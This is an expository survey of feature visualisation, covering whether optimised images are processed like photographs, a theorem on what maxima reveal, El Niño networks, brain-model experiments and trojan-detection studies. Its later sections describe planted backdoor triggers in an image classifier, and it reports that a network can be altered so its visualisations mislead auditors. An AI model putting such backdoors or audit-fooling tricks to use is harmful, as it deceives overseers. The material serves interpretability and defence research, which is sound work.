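Someone who only wants to predict responses to ordinary photographs may not need to know which of several features a network responds to, since the features will keep occurring together. It matters when one appears without the others. The images optimised for "dumbbell" in 2015 included muscular arms. Photographs of people lifting dumbbells would show arms too, but they would give a viewer little reason to suspect that the network relied on them, or that it might fail to recognise a dumbbell lying on the floor.

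## Does a network process optimised inputs as it processes natural ones?

An optimised input often activates its target far more strongly than any natural input does. The extra response could come from a part of the network that natural inputs never use. A function of two inputs is enough to show how this can happen:

f(x) = x₁ + 10·max(0, x₂ − 5)

Suppose both numbers lie between 0 and 1 in all natural inputs. The second term is then always zero, so f equals x₁ and changing x₂ has no effect. But if the search can use any values from 0 to 10, the best input is (10, 10), where f is 60. Of this, 10 comes from x₁ and 50 from x₂. Someone who saw only that input would conclude that f responds mainly to x₂.

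Whether gradient ascent reaches this input depends on where it starts. At (0.5, 0.5) the gradient is (1, 0), so ascent raises only x₁ and stops at (10, 0.5). From any start with x₂ above 5, the gradient is (1, 10) and ascent ends at (10, 10). A penalty on squared length may not help. If the penalty is 0.5‖x‖², the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 10) both score 0.5. A slightly stronger penalty makes (1, 0) the better of the two, and a slightly weaker one makes (1, 10) better.

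Training would not remove the second term. It is zero for every training input, so its coefficient could be 10 or 1,000 without changing the loss, unless training also penalises large weights.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in an ordinary trained network. They propose a sanity check: if an optimised image shows how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units on the way to the "cat" output as photographs of cats do.

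The experiment used GoogLeNet and made the optimised images with the method from *Feature Visualization*. The targets were output units, because what those units should respond to is known. For each layer, the experiment compared the activations from two images using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends on the order of the activations but not their size. If an optimised image activated every unit ten times as strongly as a photograph did, the correlation would therefore still be perfect.

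Two baselines give the correlations a scale. One is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, r_same, and the other is the average between photographs of different classes, r_diff. If r_opt is the average correlation between optimised images and photographs of the same class, the layer's score is

s = (r_opt − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

The score is 1 if the optimised images resemble photographs of their class as closely as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 if the optimised images resemble them no more than photographs of another class do. For example, if the correlations are 0.30 for the same class, 0.20 for different classes and 0.21 for optimised images, the score is 0.1.

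They counted 138 layers and sub-layers in GoogLeNet and estimated that a full comparison of all 1,000 classes would take about 1,800 years. So they picked ten classes at random, made ten optimised images for each, and compared a sample of the possible pairs. They left out photographs that the network had misclassified.

The score was close to 0 throughout the first two-thirds of the network. In these layers, an optimised image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The score rose in the last third, though some rise at the end is unavoidable because the optimiser raises the network's output for the right class. The engine series in the FordA experiment had a similar pattern, with Mahalanobis distances that were enormous at the input and mostly ordinary at the output.

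Geirhos and colleagues accept that a network's early layers, which respond to edges and textures, may process an optimised image differently from photographs. They object to the low scores in the middle layers, which, according to *Feature Visualization*, respond to parts of objects. They conclude that optimised images do not explain how networks process natural images.

### Is the check fair to optimised images?

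The scores could be low partly because the optimised images are out of distribution, so Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard networks are 10 to 15 percentage points less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. In both sets, photographs of the same class still resembled one another much more than optimised images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

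This rules out the idea that any unfamiliar image would fail, but the comparison is easier for the photographs because both photographs in a pair come from the same unfamiliar set, while each optimised image has to match an ImageNet photograph. Comparing ImageNet photographs with drawings of the same objects would be a closer parallel.

The measure also depends on where things are in the image. The largest layer has 802,816 values, one for each channel at each position, and the correlation compares them position by position. An optimised image with cats' faces scattered across it could therefore score low even if it activated the same channels as a photograph with one face in the middle. Averaging each channel over all positions before calculating the correlation would show how much of the difference comes from layout. Geirhos and colleagues got much the same results with cosine similarity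 and Pearson correlation, but those measures also depend on position.

The experiment is good evidence that images from this widely used method affect most of GoogLeNet's layers differently than photographs do. But an experiment on ten output units of one network can't support the broader conclusion about how networks process natural images, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks might give different results.

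Passing the check would not make an image trustworthy either. They give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic optimised image of a cow on grass would pass, even though the cow does not affect the unit's response.

### Starting from a photograph and staying near it

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeats the check on a method that starts from a photograph x₀ and exaggerates whatever in it activates the target. The method maximises

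a(τ(x)) − λ ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖

where a is the target's activation, h is the list of activations in one earlier layer, and τ is a random transformation that is the same for both images. The penalty keeps the network's internal response close to its response to the original photograph, while leaving the pixels free to change.

The paper averages Pearson correlations over all layers. Ordinary optimised images again scored poorly. Accentuated images scored well, and at moderate λ they resembled photographs of the class more closely than the photographs resembled one another, which is why the researchers call them "supernatural".

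That result may arise because an average tends to resemble each member of a group more than the members resemble one another. Suppose each photograph's activations combine a part shared by the whole class with an individual part of equal variance. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5, but the shared part alone has a correlation of 0.71 with each of them. An image that scores above the natural baseline may therefore exaggerate what the class has in common, which would make it a good prototype but not a typical photograph.

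Starting from a natural input kept ascent away from x₂ in the function with two inputs, but it wasn't enough to keep processing natural in the real network. With λ at zero, the network's processing of accentuated images became less like its processing of natural images and more like its processing of ordinary optimised ones. A very large λ gave excellent similarity to natural processing in early layers but worse similarity in later ones. The good scores are partly a direct result of the penalty, which restricts the activations of one layer, but the average also covers layers that the penalty doesn't measure.

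Accentuation can help explain a network's mistakes. The network had labelled a photograph of a barber's shop as a truck, and accentuating the "truck" output turned the wrinkles of a curtain into the side of a truck. But the method also adds features that the network never detected in the photograph. When the researchers accentuated "school bus" in a picture of an iguana, parts of a bus appeared, even though "school bus" was among the outputs that the iguana suppressed most. They therefore use a saliency map to hide changes in unimportant areas, and measure importance on a scale set by many photographs instead of one.

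### What the maximum says about the rest of a function

Better optimisation might solve the problem of unnatural processing, but Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit that applies even to a perfect optimiser. They treat the target as a function f whose inputs are lists of numbers between 0 and 1 and whose output is also between 0 and 1. An observer learns four things:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

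The observer sees an input that gives the lowest activation, one that gives the highest, and the two activations, and has to predict f(x) for any other input x. The theorem covers three versions of the task: predicting f(x) exactly, predicting it to within a chosen error, and predicting only whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

One prediction is always available. By guessing the midpoint between f_min and f_max for every input, the observer is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that, for many kinds of function, no method of reading the pictures can guarantee anything better. For any rule D that turns Φ(f) into predictions, there is another function f′ of the same kind with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

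max_x |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2

The proof needs only two simple functions. With a single input, they can be

f₁(x) = 2·max(0, x − 0.5)

f₂(x) = 1 − 2·max(0, 0.5 − x)

The functions f₁ and f₂ are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so an observer can receive the same four facts about each. But at x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1. Any prediction for that input is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them, and the observer can't tell whether the value is near the top or the bottom of the range.

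An observer who treats the network as a black box cannot rule out either function. Learning that f is a neural network doesn't help, because a network with one hidden neuron can compute either one. Knowing that training minimised the average loss doesn't help either, because each function is the best fit to some set of data.

The table shows how the answer changes with what the observer knows about f:

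| What the observer knows about f | Is reliable prediction possible? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No |
| It consists of flat or straight pieces | No |
| It never falls, or never rises, as the inputs increase | No |
| It is convex (it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points) | No |
| It can't be steeper than a known limit L | Only whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or minimum, and only if L is small |
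| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No |
| It is a straight line with one input | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes |

Limiting the slope helps because it rules out sudden changes between the two known points. Both f₁ and f₂ have a slope of 2 where they rise. If the observer knew that the slope could never exceed 1, the only possible function between them would be the straight line f(x) = x.

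It may seem surprising that a weighted sum isn't simple enough. Compare these two:

g₁ = 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1

g₂ = 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9

With inputs between 0 and 1, g₁ and g₂ both have a maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 1). At (1, 1), however, g₁ is 0.9 and g₂ is 0.1. The optimised inputs show only whether each weight is positive or negative, because the optimiser moves every number to one end of its range.

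Penalising the input's squared length can recover the missing information. If the inputs may also be negative, maximising each function minus 0.5‖x‖² gives (0.9, −0.1) for g₁ and (0.1, −0.9) for g₂. These are the functions' weights, the same result as for the neuron with weights (3, 4). Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could make prediction possible for such functions. The observer would still have to know that the function is a weighted sum.

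### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns guarantees, so one misleading function is enough to show that a rule isn't guaranteed to work. It doesn't establish how often trained networks contain such functions. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but they leave open how likely training on real data is to produce them. To answer that, we would need to know much more about which functions training tends to find.

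Two functions with the same maximum and minimum can differ on photographs as easily as on static, so limiting the question to natural inputs would not restore the guarantee for a black box. It might still make prediction easier in practice, if training on photographs tends to produce functions that are well-behaved on photographs.

The theorem is compatible with people scoring above chance in forced-choice tests, because a reader's way of interpreting the images may happen to suit a particular network. The theorem implies that the reader can't determine whether it does from the images alone.

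The argument also applies to maximally activating examples. Two functions can share their five or ten highest points and differ everywhere else, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer photographs to optimised images. The layer-by-layer check does give a reason, because photographs pass it by definition.

A researcher usually has more information than the four facts. Anyone who can compute gradients can also run the network on new inputs, inspect its weights, or test its behaviour at moderate activations. A single run at x = 0.5 would distinguish f₁ from f₂. The theorem rules out relying on the optimised inputs alone, but has little bearing on using them together with such tests.

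Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether simpler units are easier to interpret, as their theory suggests. They used 84 GoogLeNet units for which Zimmermann and colleagues had measured how well people predicted the units' responses. Starting from each unit's 20 strongest photographs, they ran gradient ascent and measured the angle between successive gradients, which is zero if the unit is linear along the path. Units with smaller angles at the start of the run tended to be easier for people to interpret (r = −0.36). The relationship weakened when they included all 512 steps, and a second measure, based on how far the path strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship (r = 0.02). They describe this as very preliminary evidence, which seems right given these mixed results.

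Networks trained to resist adversarial examples are another case where more structure might help, since resistance is associated with a lower maximum steepness. Geirhos and colleagues found that optimised images and photographs produced more similar activations in a ResNet-50 trained this way than in an ordinary one. For some units, a photograph produced a slightly higher activation than the optimised image. They did not report the layer-by-layer check for this network, so it isn't clear whether its middle layers also respond more similarly to the two kinds of image.

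### Uses that survive the criticism

Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone can alter a network so that its optimised images are misleading while its accuracy barely changes, from 69.1% to 68.7% in one case. They therefore advise auditors not to rely on optimised images when someone else has trained the network.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues still consider the method useful for studying what the parts of a network do. On their 2024 conference poster, they recommend using it to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them. In the paper, they add that researchers should combine optimised images with other evidence, such as dataset examples, and run the layer-by-layer check on any new visualisation method.

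*Probing the Probes* (2025) uses the method in roughly this way. It studies concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer's activations that stand for a concept such as "boat" or "horse". If v is such a direction and h(x) is the layer's activations, it maximises

h(x)·v / ‖h(x)‖

Dividing the objective by the length of h(x) means that scaling up all the activations together doesn't increase it, so optimising the image has to change their proportions. The researchers compared the resulting images with natural examples of each concept and found the same patterns in both. This makes it less likely that the patterns come only from unnatural inputs, but both kinds of image could still share a misleading feature, as in the example of cows on grass.

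For some purposes, an unnatural response is the important finding. Suppose x₂ in the function at the start of this section comes from a sensor that normally reads between 0 and 1. If a fault makes it read 7, the output jumps by 20. An optimised input could reveal this danger, but no collection of natural inputs would. *Feature Accentuation* acknowledges a similar conflict in its method, because finding features that a network relies on by mistake may require images that depart from the original photograph.

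### Newer methods and checks

Methods from 2025 and 2026 are designed to make optimised images more like natural ones. One of them, VITAL, optimises images to match the activations of real photographs, so similar activations in the matched layers would be little evidence that the network processes the images as it does natural ones. The layers in between could provide a fairer test. For ResNet-50, Görgün and colleagues found that matching only the outputs of the first and last blocks was enough to produce high-quality images, so activations in most of the network could still differ from those for photographs. VITAL also sorts activations before comparing them, which discards their positions in the image, so an image could match the photographs perfectly by that measure and still have a low position-by-position correlation with them.

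Zhou and colleagues, who sample images instead of maximising activation, matched the target's activation across the methods they compared, but images can produce the same activation in different ways. In the two-input function, (1, 0) and (0, 5.1) both give an activation of 1, the first through x₁ and the second through x₂. Applying the layer-by-layer check to samples from their diffusion method would show whether images that look natural also produce activations like those of natural images.

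Similar activations don't prove that a network computes its output in the same way either. A unit can be active for two images but affect the output for only one of them. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) addresses this problem in attribution research, which estimates how much each part of an input contributes to the output. Many tests of attribution alter the input and observe the result, but the network may process the altered input differently. The paper uses squared error and cosine similarity to measure how close each layer's activations stay to their original values. It treats this as evidence of similarity only, and adds a separate intervention to test whether the output still depends on the same parts of the network.

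Researchers could test optimised images in the same way. They could find the units that a class score depends on for photographs of that class, switch them off, and compare how far the score falls for the photographs and for the optimised image. In the two-input function, removing x₁ reduces the output to zero for every natural input. For the optimised input (10, 10), it would reduce the output only from 60 to 50, which shows that most of the activation came from x₂.

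## Does the method find the right answer where that answer is already known?

Researchers can also check optimised inputs by making them for a task where they already know the right answer. If a network can recognise El Niño, an input optimised for "El Niño" should look like the maps in climate textbooks. *TSViz* includes a small test of this kind. Its pressure channel never contained an anomaly, and optimising the input hardly changed that channel.

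Producing the expected picture is weaker evidence that a method is sound if it took many attempts. Suppose that with any given settings, a sound method produces the expected picture nine times in ten and an unsound one does so once in ten. A success on the first attempt is then nine times as likely with the sound method as with the unsound one. But researchers often adjust the penalty, the starting point or the number of steps, and stop when the expected picture appears. If they try up to 20 independent settings, even the unsound method will produce it 88% of the time, so their success is hardly any evidence that the method is sound.

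If the pattern were unfamiliar, nobody would know when to stop adjusting. Familiar patterns also tend to be strong and simple, which is often why people discovered them first. A method that recovers them may therefore still miss subtler ones.

### Recovering El Niño

El Niño and La Niña are opposite phases of a fluctuation in the tropical Pacific, whose surface is unusually warm during El Niño and unusually cool during La Niña. Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2019), in *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*, trained a small network to tell them apart using monthly maps of sea-surface temperature from 1880 to 2017. Each value on the maps was a departure from the local average, with the long-term trend removed. The labels came from an index that averages these departures over a rectangle in the east-central tropical Pacific. They used only months when the index was above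 0.5 or below −0.5.

The network had two hidden layers of eight neurons each, and it classified all 654 training maps and all 168 test maps correctly. Toms and colleagues then used inverse optimisation to adjust a map of zeros towards one that the network would classify as El Niño with complete confidence. Across the tropical Pacific, the optimised map resembled the average of 337 real El Niño months in shape and strength. Starting from random noise gave much the same pattern. Elsewhere, such as in the Atlantic, the optimised map differed from the real average in size and sign.

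The agreement in shape is more informative than the agreement in strength, because the final strength depends on when descent stops. A softmax output never quite reaches 1, so descent can keep strengthening the map for as long as it runs.

The map was not covered in noise, although the objective had no smoothness penalty. One likely reason is that training included a very strong penalty on the squared weights of the first layer. Its effect is easiest to see in a linear model that minimises

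Σ_i (w·x_i − y_i)² + α‖w‖²

where x_i is a map and y_i is 1 for El Niño and −1 for La Niña. When α is very large, the best weights are approximately

w ≈ (1/α) Σ_i y_i x_i

This is the sum of the El Niño maps minus the sum of the La Niña maps, divided by a constant. The weights therefore look like the textbook pattern, and gradient ascent from zero reproduces them. In the earlier example with correlated inputs, where the target output was x₂, ordinary training gives the weights (0, 1), but a very strong penalty gives weights proportional to (8, 1). The network then depends on both inputs, so an optimised input can both resemble the data and describe the network correctly.

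The El Niño network isn't linear, but the penalty probably had a similar effect on it. Toms and colleagues report that their conclusions held for penalties between 5 and 50. A network trained with little or no penalty might give a much noisier map.

The right answer is also debatable. The index depends only on the temperatures in its rectangle, so a network could classify nearly every map correctly by averaging those temperatures and ignoring the rest of the world. Its optimised input would be a warm rectangle. A climate scientist would recognise the broader pattern that Toms and colleagues recovered, but the task didn't require the network to learn it.

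The task offers little support for their suggestion that the network needed its nonlinearity, because averaging a rectangle is a linear calculation. They base the suggestion on a regression method that identified the phase correctly for only 81.5% of the maps. That method probably did worse than the network because it measured each place's relationship with the index separately, instead of finding the weights that work best together.

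### Comparison with relevance maps

Toms and colleagues also used layerwise relevance propagation, which starts with a real map and divides the network's output among the places that contributed to it. Working backwards from the output, it gives each neuron a share of the relevance of the neurons it feeds into. Leaving out the constants, the rule for most layers is

R_i = Σ_j ( a_i w⁺_ij / Σ_k a_k w⁺_kj ) R_j

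where R_j is the relevance of neuron j, a_i is the activation of neuron i in the layer before, and w⁺_ij is the weight between them, or zero if that weight is negative. If a neuron with a relevance of 6 receives activations of 1 and 2 through equal positive weights, the two neurons that sent them get relevances of 2 and 4.

Averaged over all El Niño months, the relevance was mostly in the tropical Pacific, with a smaller area in the North Pacific, where ocean temperatures are known to vary with El Niño. The Atlantic did not stand out. The optimised map also has values in the Atlantic, but a reader could not tell from that map alone that they mattered less.

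The relevance maps also separated two types of El Niño, with the relevance shifting to match where the warming was strongest. This was the eastern Pacific in some events, such as the one in 1998, and the central Pacific in others, such as the one in 1987. The optimised map blended the two types, much as a single optimised image can mix several facets of a neuron. Toms and colleagues suggest that starting the optimisation from a real map instead of zeros could help, but they didn't test this.

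In the last step back to the input, the rule for these relevance maps divides relevance according to the squared weights, regardless of the temperatures in the map. Every relevance map is therefore a mixture of eight fixed patterns, one for each neuron in the first hidden layer. These mixtures were enough to distinguish two types of El Niño, but might not show finer differences.

In a harder task, the network used sea-surface temperatures to predict whether a place on the west coast of North America would be warmer or cooler than average about 60 days later. It was right 67% of the time. The optimised map and the relevance maps both highlighted the tropical and North Pacific, which earlier studies had identified as sources of predictability for that coast.

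Toms and colleagues also varied the dates of the ocean maps, from 180 days before the land temperatures to 60 days after them. The network and the regression method gave different answers for maps from the same time as the land temperatures or from 60 days later. The network then relied mainly on the North Pacific, while regression still emphasised the tropics. Toms and colleagues favour the network's answer because it was slightly more accurate and because an earlier study had found a separate influence from the North Pacific. This is reasonable, but it shows how much the interpretation depends on previous knowledge. The roughly 18,000 daily training examples also contain less independent information than their number suggests, because each label averages 60 days and neighbouring examples overlap. Fifty years contain only about 300 separate 60-day periods.

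### Recording from animals

Brains allow a different test, in which researchers fit a network to recordings of brain activity, optimise an image to excite part of that network, and then show the image to the subject. When the method is applied to an artificial network alone, the response to the optimised image is already known, because the optimiser measures it at every step. But a model of a brain only approximates it, so an image that excites the model may not excite the real neurons.

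Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used this approach in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (2019) to push the activity of sites in a monkey's V4, an intermediate stage of the visual cortex, beyond naturally occurring levels. Their earlier paper, *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis* (2018), described a preliminary version in two macaques. They fitted the model using responses to 640 images of objects on unrelated backgrounds, ran 700 steps of gradient ascent from random pixels, and showed the resulting images to the monkeys on later days.

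At 41 of 62 sites, at least one of five optimised images produced a higher firing rate than any of the 640 images had. When the optimised images also had to keep firing low at the other sites, this happened at only 19 sites. The comparison depends on the size of the image set, since the best of a million photographs would probably have excited the sites more than the best of 640.

Walker and colleagues did similar work on mice in 2019, using a procedure called an inception loop. A later study of mouse visual cortex, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, used the same procedure. The researchers recorded thousands of neurons while mice saw 5,100 photographs, trained convolutional networks to predict the responses, and then showed the mice images made with the model while recording the same neurons.

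Also in 2019, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, in *Evolving images for visual neurons using a deep generative network*, worked without a model of the neurons. No one can run backpropagation through a living brain, so they used a genetic algorithm instead of gradients. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, describe how the method combines this algorithm with an image generator in a loop. The generator draws images from a set of codes, the neuron's responses determine which codes to keep, and small changes to those codes produce the next set. According to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, which used such a loop, the generator was of the same kind as the one in DGN-AM. Its images can therefore include details typical of the generator, but the responses are recorded from real neurons.

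All these groups measured how neurons responded to the new images. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* instead ran the inversion on a model. The researchers fitted a network to recordings from the primary visual cortex of monkeys, then adjusted random pixels until the predicted firing rate of a chosen neuron reached a set value. The images produced by this inverse optimisation show what the model predicts will excite the neuron.

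### Showing optimised images to people

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, extended these tests to people using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They took activations from 21 layers of Inception V3, a network trained to classify photographs, and built a regression model that used them to predict the brain's responses to two hours of film clips.

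Many parts of the visual cortex respond to similar things, so an image optimised for one region could easily excite several. To avoid this, they changed the regression weights before the search. If z holds a region's standardised weights, z̄ is their average over five regions, and f(x) holds the network's activations for image x, they maximised

s(x) = (z − z̄) · f(x) / ‖z − z̄‖

This rewards an image for exciting one region more than the average of the five.

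Researchers first optimised images for single voxels, the small blocks into which fMRI divides the brain. Each part of V2, an early visual area, responds to a particular part of the visual field. Images for voxels in the upper part of V2 on the left side of the brain had strong contrast at the lower right, while images for voxels in the lower part of V2 on the right side had strong contrast at the upper left. These are the positions neuroscientists would expect. The check is especially useful because a position is harder to read into an ambiguous picture than a face is.

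Participants in the scanner saw images optimised for whole brain regions. The paper reports two people's results separately, and in each person four of the five regions responded most strongly to the images optimised for them. The difference was statistically significant in the face, body and scene regions for one person, but only in the face region for the other.

Shinkle and Lescroart also made images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. V3 (another early visual area), the face region and the body region each responded significantly more strongly to the images made for them. The scene region also responded more strongly to its images, but not significantly so, and the images made for an object region did not produce that region's strongest response.

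This is good evidence that the images work on real brains, at least for faces. However, they were compared with images optimised for other regions, so the results don't show whether they excite a face region more than an ordinary photograph of a face would. The single-voxel images are less well tested than the others. Shinkle and Lescroart changed the starting image and the treatment of colour to make these images easier to interpret, but they leave open how the changes affect brain responses.

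Shinkle and Lescroart then looked beyond the familiar regions. Some voxels in the parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, produced scene-like images, which matches a scene area that other researchers had recently reported. Other voxels, just behind a known scene region, produced shapes like upright bodies. No earlier finding supports this second result, and Shinkle and Lescroart say it needs to be tested in an experiment.

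### Testing only a model of the brain

Bladon and Bent (2026) asked whether images optimised for seven regions of the TRIBE v2 model agree with what neuroscientists know about those regions. A good match would suggest that the model has learnt how the visual cortex is organised. It can't show that the images would excite a person's brain, because Bladon and Bent did not measure any brains.

The search maximised the average predicted activation in the target region minus the average in the rest of the cortex, with a small penalty on the strength of the image's waves. The results agreed well with expectations for several regions. Images for V1, the earliest visual area, consisted of small edges, and those for V4 had curves two to three times as large. Images for the face region contained eyes, noses and mouths. Images for a region that responds to motion had streaks like those in a long-exposure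 photograph, although the search could only change a still image.

Images optimised for a region that responds to places contained mostly straight horizontal and diagonal lines. This is consistent with the textbook answer, since buildings and rooms have many straight lines, but Bladon and Bent decline to call the result a scene. Someone who didn't already know what the region does could not have worked it out from the lines alone.

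The predicted activations distinguished the areas less clearly than the pictures did. The image for V3 activated V4 (0.251) more than V3 (0.179), and the image for V2 activated V1 (0.158) slightly more than V2 (0.138). The paper's summary of these results mentions only V3 as an exception. Some overlap is expected, because neighbouring early areas respond to similar things.

Bladon and Bent did five runs for each region from different random starts, and the run with the highest activation did not always produce the most recognisable image. The clearest face they produced did not have the highest activation among the face images. They used it in the main figure instead of one of the original five, as the caption explains, and they recommend choosing representative images by inspection. In *ADAPT*, by contrast, prompts with higher activations tended to be easier to interpret.

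That advice weakens the test. Picking the most face-like image for a face region makes agreement with the textbook more likely, and someone studying an unfamiliar region wouldn't know what to pick. The choice of colour raises the same concern. Colour images of faces reached almost the same activation as grey ones (0.343 compared with 0.339) but had fine texture laid over the face, and Bladon and Bent chose grey because they considered its activation a truer measure of the response to faces. However, they used the same settings for all seven regions, and the reported trials of different settings concentrated on the face region, so the results for the other six are a fairer test.

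The textbook answers may also be incomplete. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* points out that a single neuron in the visual cortex might respond strongly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Even neurons in V1, which textbooks describe as edge detectors, often respond more strongly to particular photographs than to edges. An optimised image of an edge could therefore match the textbook but leave out much of what excites the neuron.

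### Planting a feature in a network

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by putting the answer into the network themselves. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, trained a ResNet-50 to make specific mistakes whenever an image contained a certain trigger. Such a planted behaviour is called a trojan. They added triggers to a small share of the training images, or found images that already contained them, and gave those images a wrong label. They planted 12 triggers of three kinds:

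| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| A small patch added to the image | A smiley face makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| A visual style applied to the whole image | The texture of a jaguar's coat makes it answer "vizsla", a breed of dog | 82–100% |
| An object that occurs naturally in the image | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

The last column shows that the network had learnt every trigger, at least in part. A poor result here therefore suggests a problem with the interpretation method or the people using it, whereas in the El Niño experiment it could have meant that the network had learnt something else.

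The study tested nine methods that generate images or search for revealing ones. For each trigger, people saw the ten best images from one method and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would score 12.5%. Each method had 100 participants, and another 100 saw the images from all nine.

With the best method, people found the right trigger 49% of the time. Under the simple model of guessing used for the two-option tests, this means that they knew the answer in about 42% of cases. The Fourier method from *Feature Visualization* showed no convincing success, whether it optimised the class output or neurons in the layer before it. One of the better methods also optimised the class output, but used a small network to compute the colour at each position in the image.

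The Fourier images may still be correct, because the "bullfrog" output still responds to bullfrogs and an image of one shows something that excites it. The output also responds separately to the smiley face, which a search for the strongest response can easily miss. The test therefore measures whether a method finds everything important that an output responds to, which is harder than finding one such thing.

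Some of the most successful methods searched for a patch that changes the network's answer when pasted into an unrelated photograph, which was more suitable than optimising a whole image. Two of them used an image generator to make the patches. SNAFUE, another of the best, used such patches to find similar natural images and kept those that fooled the network most effectively.

Casper and colleagues found that showing the images from all nine methods together gave the best overall result, though the advantage was not statistically significant. They warn that real faults may be much harder to find than planted ones, because training on planted triggers tends to create unusually strong associations. The multiple-choice format also makes the test easier than a real investigation, where the investigator has no list of eight candidates that includes the right one.

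### A test with secret triggers

The paper made the 12 triggers public, so anyone developing a new method could keep adjusting it until it found them. The network also contained four triggers that the researchers kept secret. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) invited others to find these by any means, and report the results in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. All four were natural objects: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

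| Entry | Approach | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| TextCAVs | Ranks words by how sensitive the network is to the concepts they name | 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Trains an image generator to make patches that fool the network | 4 |
| FEUD | Optimises a patch, describes it in words and refines it with a diffusion model | 3 |
| Prototype Generation | Optimises pixels with weak priors and a diversity term | 3 |
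| SNAFUE | Searches for natural images that work as patches | 1 |

These results are more convincing than the scores for the public triggers, because the entrants couldn't tell when they had reached the right answer. Prototype Generation, the entry closest to ordinary activation maximisation, found three of the four. Its developers, Tagade and Rumbelow, had to maximise cosine similarity instead of the class score, which tended to hide the triggers behind stronger natural features. They report that natural features still dominated many of the images, and doubt that the method is practical for finding trojans on a large scale.

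The two entries that found all four triggers used methods that can compare the altered network with a normal one. An investigator may not have that advantage, because if a fault arose in ordinary training, there may be no sound version of the network to compare. TextCAVs also doesn't optimise an input, so its success is no evidence that optimised images work.

In the other part of the competition, RFLA-Gen2 beat the record of 49% on the 12 public triggers. Across the two studies, at least one method helped people to find each of the patches and natural objects, but the styles remained hard to find. Casper and colleagues suggest that current techniques may be poor at showing a style, or that people may be unable to recognise one from the images. Weak learning can't be the reason, since the style triggers worked far more reliably than the natural objects did.
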